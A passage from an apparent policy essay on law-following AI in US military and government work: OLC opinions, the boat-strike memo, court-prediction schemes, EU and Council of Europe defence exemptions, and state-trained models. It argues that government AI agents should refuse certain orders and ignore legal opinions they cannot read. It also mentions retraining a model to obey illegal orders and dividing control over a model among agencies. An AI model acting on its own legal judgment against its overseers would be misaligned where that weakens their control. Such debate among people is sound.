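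Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would leave more to the executive. Her bill would require written approval from an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs for the most dangerous uses, such as lethal targeting and domestic surveillance, according to her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026).

Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, while the Senate's was still a committee text. The version the House committee approved in June was less specific about AI and deferred more to the Pentagon.

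In a democracy, a legislature is the best body to choose the designated law. It debates in public, its rule applies to every supplier, and voters can replace its members. Foreigners have no vote, which is one reason for the legislature to write a peremptory minimum into the statute. The statute also needs precise wording. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives a president 60 days to end "hostilities" that Congress has not authorised, but does not define the word. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not count as hostilities. In 2025 the Trump administration argued the same about its strikes on suspected drug boats, on the grounds that the crews could not endanger American forces.

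### The president's lawyers

Within the American executive branch, the president has the final say on what the law means. He usually leaves this to the attorney general, who delegates most of it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small part of the Justice Department. Agencies treat OLC's opinions as binding unless the president or the attorney general overrules them. OLC lawyers wrote the very narrow definition of torture in 2002. In 2011 the office's acting head reportedly thought that the Libya bombing amounted to hostilities, but Obama preferred other lawyers' advice. Under an executive order that Trump signed in February 2025, the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general bind all executive-branch employees in their official work.

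O'Keefe and colleagues ask, but do not decide, whether a statute requiring law-following AI would unconstitutionally intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law, since an AI agent might refuse to act on an interpretation the president had adopted.

A president could argue that the Constitution makes him responsible for executing the laws, and that he cannot do this if software rejects his reading of them. The software's reading would come from unelected engineers. The executive branch also needs to interpret the law consistently. If the State Department's agent and the Pentagon's agent interpreted the same treaty differently, foreign governments would not know which to believe.

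Congress would have a strong reply. The Constitution gives it the power to fund the government and to make rules for the armed forces, and it has already required soldiers to obey only lawful orders. If a soldier refuses an order that OLC has approved, a military judge decides whether the order was lawful. A statute about which AI systems agencies may use would also leave the president free to state his view and give the job to a human, though this argument gets weaker as agents replace the humans. The statute would probably be safest where an agent refuses to do something Congress has made a crime, such as torture, and most vulnerable where an agent obstructs the president's command of a war Congress has authorised.

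### Deferring to the opinion on boat strikes

The American campaign against suspected drug boats shows what deference to OLC could mean. It began on 2 September 2025 and has killed 234 people, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's press release *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). The ACLU is suing to obtain the legal opinion behind the strikes. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) dates the opinion to September 2025, though officials who spoke to The Intercept (2025) placed it in the summer.

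The opinion is secret, but officials have described parts of it. It treats the United States as in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The Pentagon relied on it when telling Congress that the president had determined that cartel smugglers were "unlawful combatants", according to a CNN report that KVIA carried. Two sources told The Intercept that OLC considers the drugs themselves a lawful military target because their sale funds the cartels' side of the conflict. OLC also concluded that the troops involved would not face prosecution, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*.

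The argument about money has a precedent, although many other governments reject the idea that an army may attack whatever funds its enemy. In 2015 American aircraft destroyed tanker trucks that carried oil for the Islamic State. But the Islamic State was fighting a war across Iraq and Syria, and the aircraft first dropped leaflets telling the drivers to run.

Critics mostly attack the premise that there is a war. An analysis in Just Security concludes that the strikes cannot be war crimes because there is no armed conflict, so ordinary law on killing would govern them. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told CNN that the government's logic would let it use lethal force against any group that traffics drugs into the country, KION reports. *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump's Claims* (Goddard, 2025) quotes a New York Times report that the premise rests heavily on the White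 House's own assertions. If an AI agent had to accept the opinion, the president could assert that a war exists, his lawyers could assume that he was right, and the agent would treat their conclusion as law.

An officer might ask an AI agent to plan a strike on a boat, and later a second strike on survivors clinging to the wreck. On 2 September 2025, a second strike of this kind killed two survivors of the first. The White House said the admiral in charge had acted within the law to make sure the boat was destroyed. But the Pentagon's manual on the law of war gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order.

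| How the agent treats OLC's opinion | Strike on the boat | Second strike on the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Binding on law and facts | Plans it | Refuses, unless the opinion also covers survivors |
| Binding on law only | Asks for evidence of organised fighting with the cartel, and refuses if there is none | Refuses |
| One argument among others | Probably refuses | Refuses |

Separating law from facts would therefore block many actions even if the agent accepted OLC's legal theory. But OLC's lawyers may leave the agent little to check. Pompilio (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* that the Justice Department published a redacted OLC opinion in January 2026 on the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Another article in Just Security criticises that opinion for relying heavily on the president's determinations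 of both fact and law.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. On 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer found that the Pentagon had treated the boat-strike opinion as its "effective law", according to the ACLU. He rejected two of the government's reasons for withholding the opinion and ordered the government to show it to him. *'Misapprehension of the law'* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reports that the government asked him to reconsider. The two sides were still arguing over a third reason in late November, according to *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* (Kalmbacher, 2026).

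Engelmayer also pointed out that a commander could follow the opinion without reading it, if somebody passed on its conclusions. An AI agent could be in the same position if its instructions contained only a sentence stating that OLC had approved the strikes. It could not tell whether the opinion covered a particular boat or whether the lawyers had made a mistake.

On routine matters, such as which budget may pay for a new office, the agent should normally follow OLC, because agencies need consistent answers and a wrong answer is easy to correct. When somebody could die, the agent should give no weight to an opinion it cannot read, and it should not accept the president's account of the facts as proof. Congress could write this rule into a procurement law, and it could also stop the strikes directly. *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (Bert, 2026), a 1 December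 article by a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, urges Congress to stop them through the defence bill.

### Predicting what a court would decide

If agents predicted how a court would rule, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, the president's lawyers would have much less power over the agents. But judges may never rule on the most dangerous acts. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda preacher in Yemen, asked a federal court to stop the government from killing his son. The judge held that the father had no standing to sue and that courts could not review this kind of military decision. He dismissed the case, and a drone killed al-Awlaki the next year.

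An agent that predicted only the outcome of the father's lawsuit would have been right that the government would win, but that prediction would not have shown whether the killing was legal. The agent should instead predict how a court would rule if it had to decide that question. This correction is sensible, but it removes the method's main advantage, that real judges check the answer. If no court has considered a question, a prediction about an imaginary ruling is hard to distinguish from the agent's own opinion. The families of two Trinidadian men who died in a boat strike have sued the government, so judges may yet rule on part of that campaign.

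Designers would also have to specify which court's rulings the agent should predict. In Medellín's case, an agent predicting the International Court of Justice would have refused to prepare the execution, while one predicting the US Supreme Court would have gone ahead. The choice of court can therefore determine whether the agent follows domestic or international law, even if no one openly decides that question.

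The other problem is that one judge could redirect all of a government's AI agents at once. In American law, a district judge's decision does not bind other judges, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that district judges probably lack the power to block a policy for people who are not parties to the case. If every agent changed its behaviour after one district ruling, that ruling would have the nationwide effect that the Supreme Court had denied it. Agents could avoid this by obeying the ruling for the people who sued, and changing their general behaviour only after a higher court had agreed.

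O'Keefe and colleagues' alternative, a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country, builds on an existing practice. Congress sends certain election cases to three judges instead of one, because the public is more likely to accept the result. However, American federal courts decide only real disputes, so an agency could not ask the panel for advice before its agent acted. In 1793, for example, the Supreme Court refused to answer President Washington's questions about neutrality in the war between Britain and France. Canada's government can get such advice, because Canadian law lets it refer legal questions to the Supreme Court of Canada, as it did in the 1990s on whether Quebec could secede.

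In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court similarly reviews the government's procedures each year for choosing surveillance targets and protecting Americans' privacy under Section 702. Congress could have a court review the legal instructions given to military and police AI agents in the same way, including any secret legal opinions behind those instructions. The existing court usually hears only from the government, though since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side. A court for AI agents should appoint them whenever the government proposes a new reading of the law.

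### What international bodies can do

International courts and committees could offer interpretations that no single government controls, but few can make a government comply. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, in advance or for that case. Nicaragua sued the United States there in 1984 for mining its harbours and arming rebels. The United States stopped taking part after the Court ruled that it had jurisdiction. It lost the case in 1986 and then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. By then it had also withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, so a country whose citizens died in a boat strike would need a treaty that allows it to sue the United States there.

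The Court also gives non-binding advisory opinions to UN bodies that ask for them. The General Assembly could ask whether states may use weapons that cannot refuse an unlawful order. The answer might take two years, but any designer could then use it.

Committees of independent experts monitor the main human-rights treaties. States elect the 18 members of one of these, the Human Rights Committee, which reviews governments' reports and publishes general comments on what the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights means. In its 2018 comment on the right to life, the committee said that states should not develop autonomous weapons unless they have established that using them would comply with that right. It can hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have accepted this procedure, and neither the United States nor Britain has.

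None of these bodies can inspect a ministry's AI agent or answer its questions in the middle of an operation. A legislature could still give them influence by designating the Covenant "as the Human Rights Committee interprets it". Agents would then follow interpretations that the government might reject. Some legislators would object that this gives power to 18 people their voters did not choose. The legislature could reserve the right to reject a particular interpretation by public vote, which would at least force it to explain why.

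### The defence and security exemptions

The new AI laws barely address the uses that most need a designated law. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Constantin (2026) argues in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that a European company that refused a military use of its model could rely only on its contract.

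The preamble to the Act gives two reasons for the exemption. National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and international law is a more suitable framework for military AI, particularly when it uses lethal force. The second reason has some merit, but relying on international law leaves each army to decide how its AI should apply that law. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, they will cover AI used in ordinary government work, such as helping to decide asylum claims or benefits. They will require risk management and human oversight, but they will not require the system to refuse illegal instructions.

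The Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. The AI convention requires states to ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it excludes national defence altogether. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights law.

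That condition matters because the older human-rights treaties have no similar exemption. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's bulk interception of communications, a national-security programme, lacked adequate safeguards and violated the rights to privacy and free expression. If a British intelligence agency gave the same work to an AI agent, the European Convention would still apply, even if the newer AI treaty exempted the work. The main difference is that the AI laws try to make governments check a system before they use it, while the human-rights court usually rules years after the harm.

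### When the state trains its own model

A private supplier can refuse a contract, publish its objections or sue, but these checks disappear if the state trains the model itself. They are limited even in the United States. Constantin reports that the Pentagon said in September it had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

In 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese army described a military-intelligence tool they had built on Llama, a model that Meta lets people download. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to stop them. A government could similarly download a model that follows the law and retrain it to obey illegal orders.

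State development can also make a model easier to check. In September 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and methods anyone can inspect. Outsiders don't have to ask the government before testing whether it follows Swiss law. No army will publish the model that chooses its targets, but a benefits agency has little reason to keep its model secret.

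For a secret model, the remaining checks are inside the state. The legislature can withhold money for chips and data centres, and can require an independent office to test the model before use. That office should have its own budget, report directly to the legislature, and share no superior with the engineers. American inspectors general were supposed to have some of this independence, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the legally required notice. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

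Governments can also divide control over the model. One agency could train it, another could test it, and a third could hold the cryptographic key needed to run it on government computers. An official who wanted the model to break the law for them would then need accomplices in all three agencies. This is useful protection against a rogue minister or general, but less so against a ruler who appoints the heads of all three.

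In such a country, much depends on whether people will still refuse orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit was supposed to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed. If the plotters had instead used AI agents trained to obey them, the state engineers who trained the agents would have had to refuse months earlier, when they might not have known what the agents were for.
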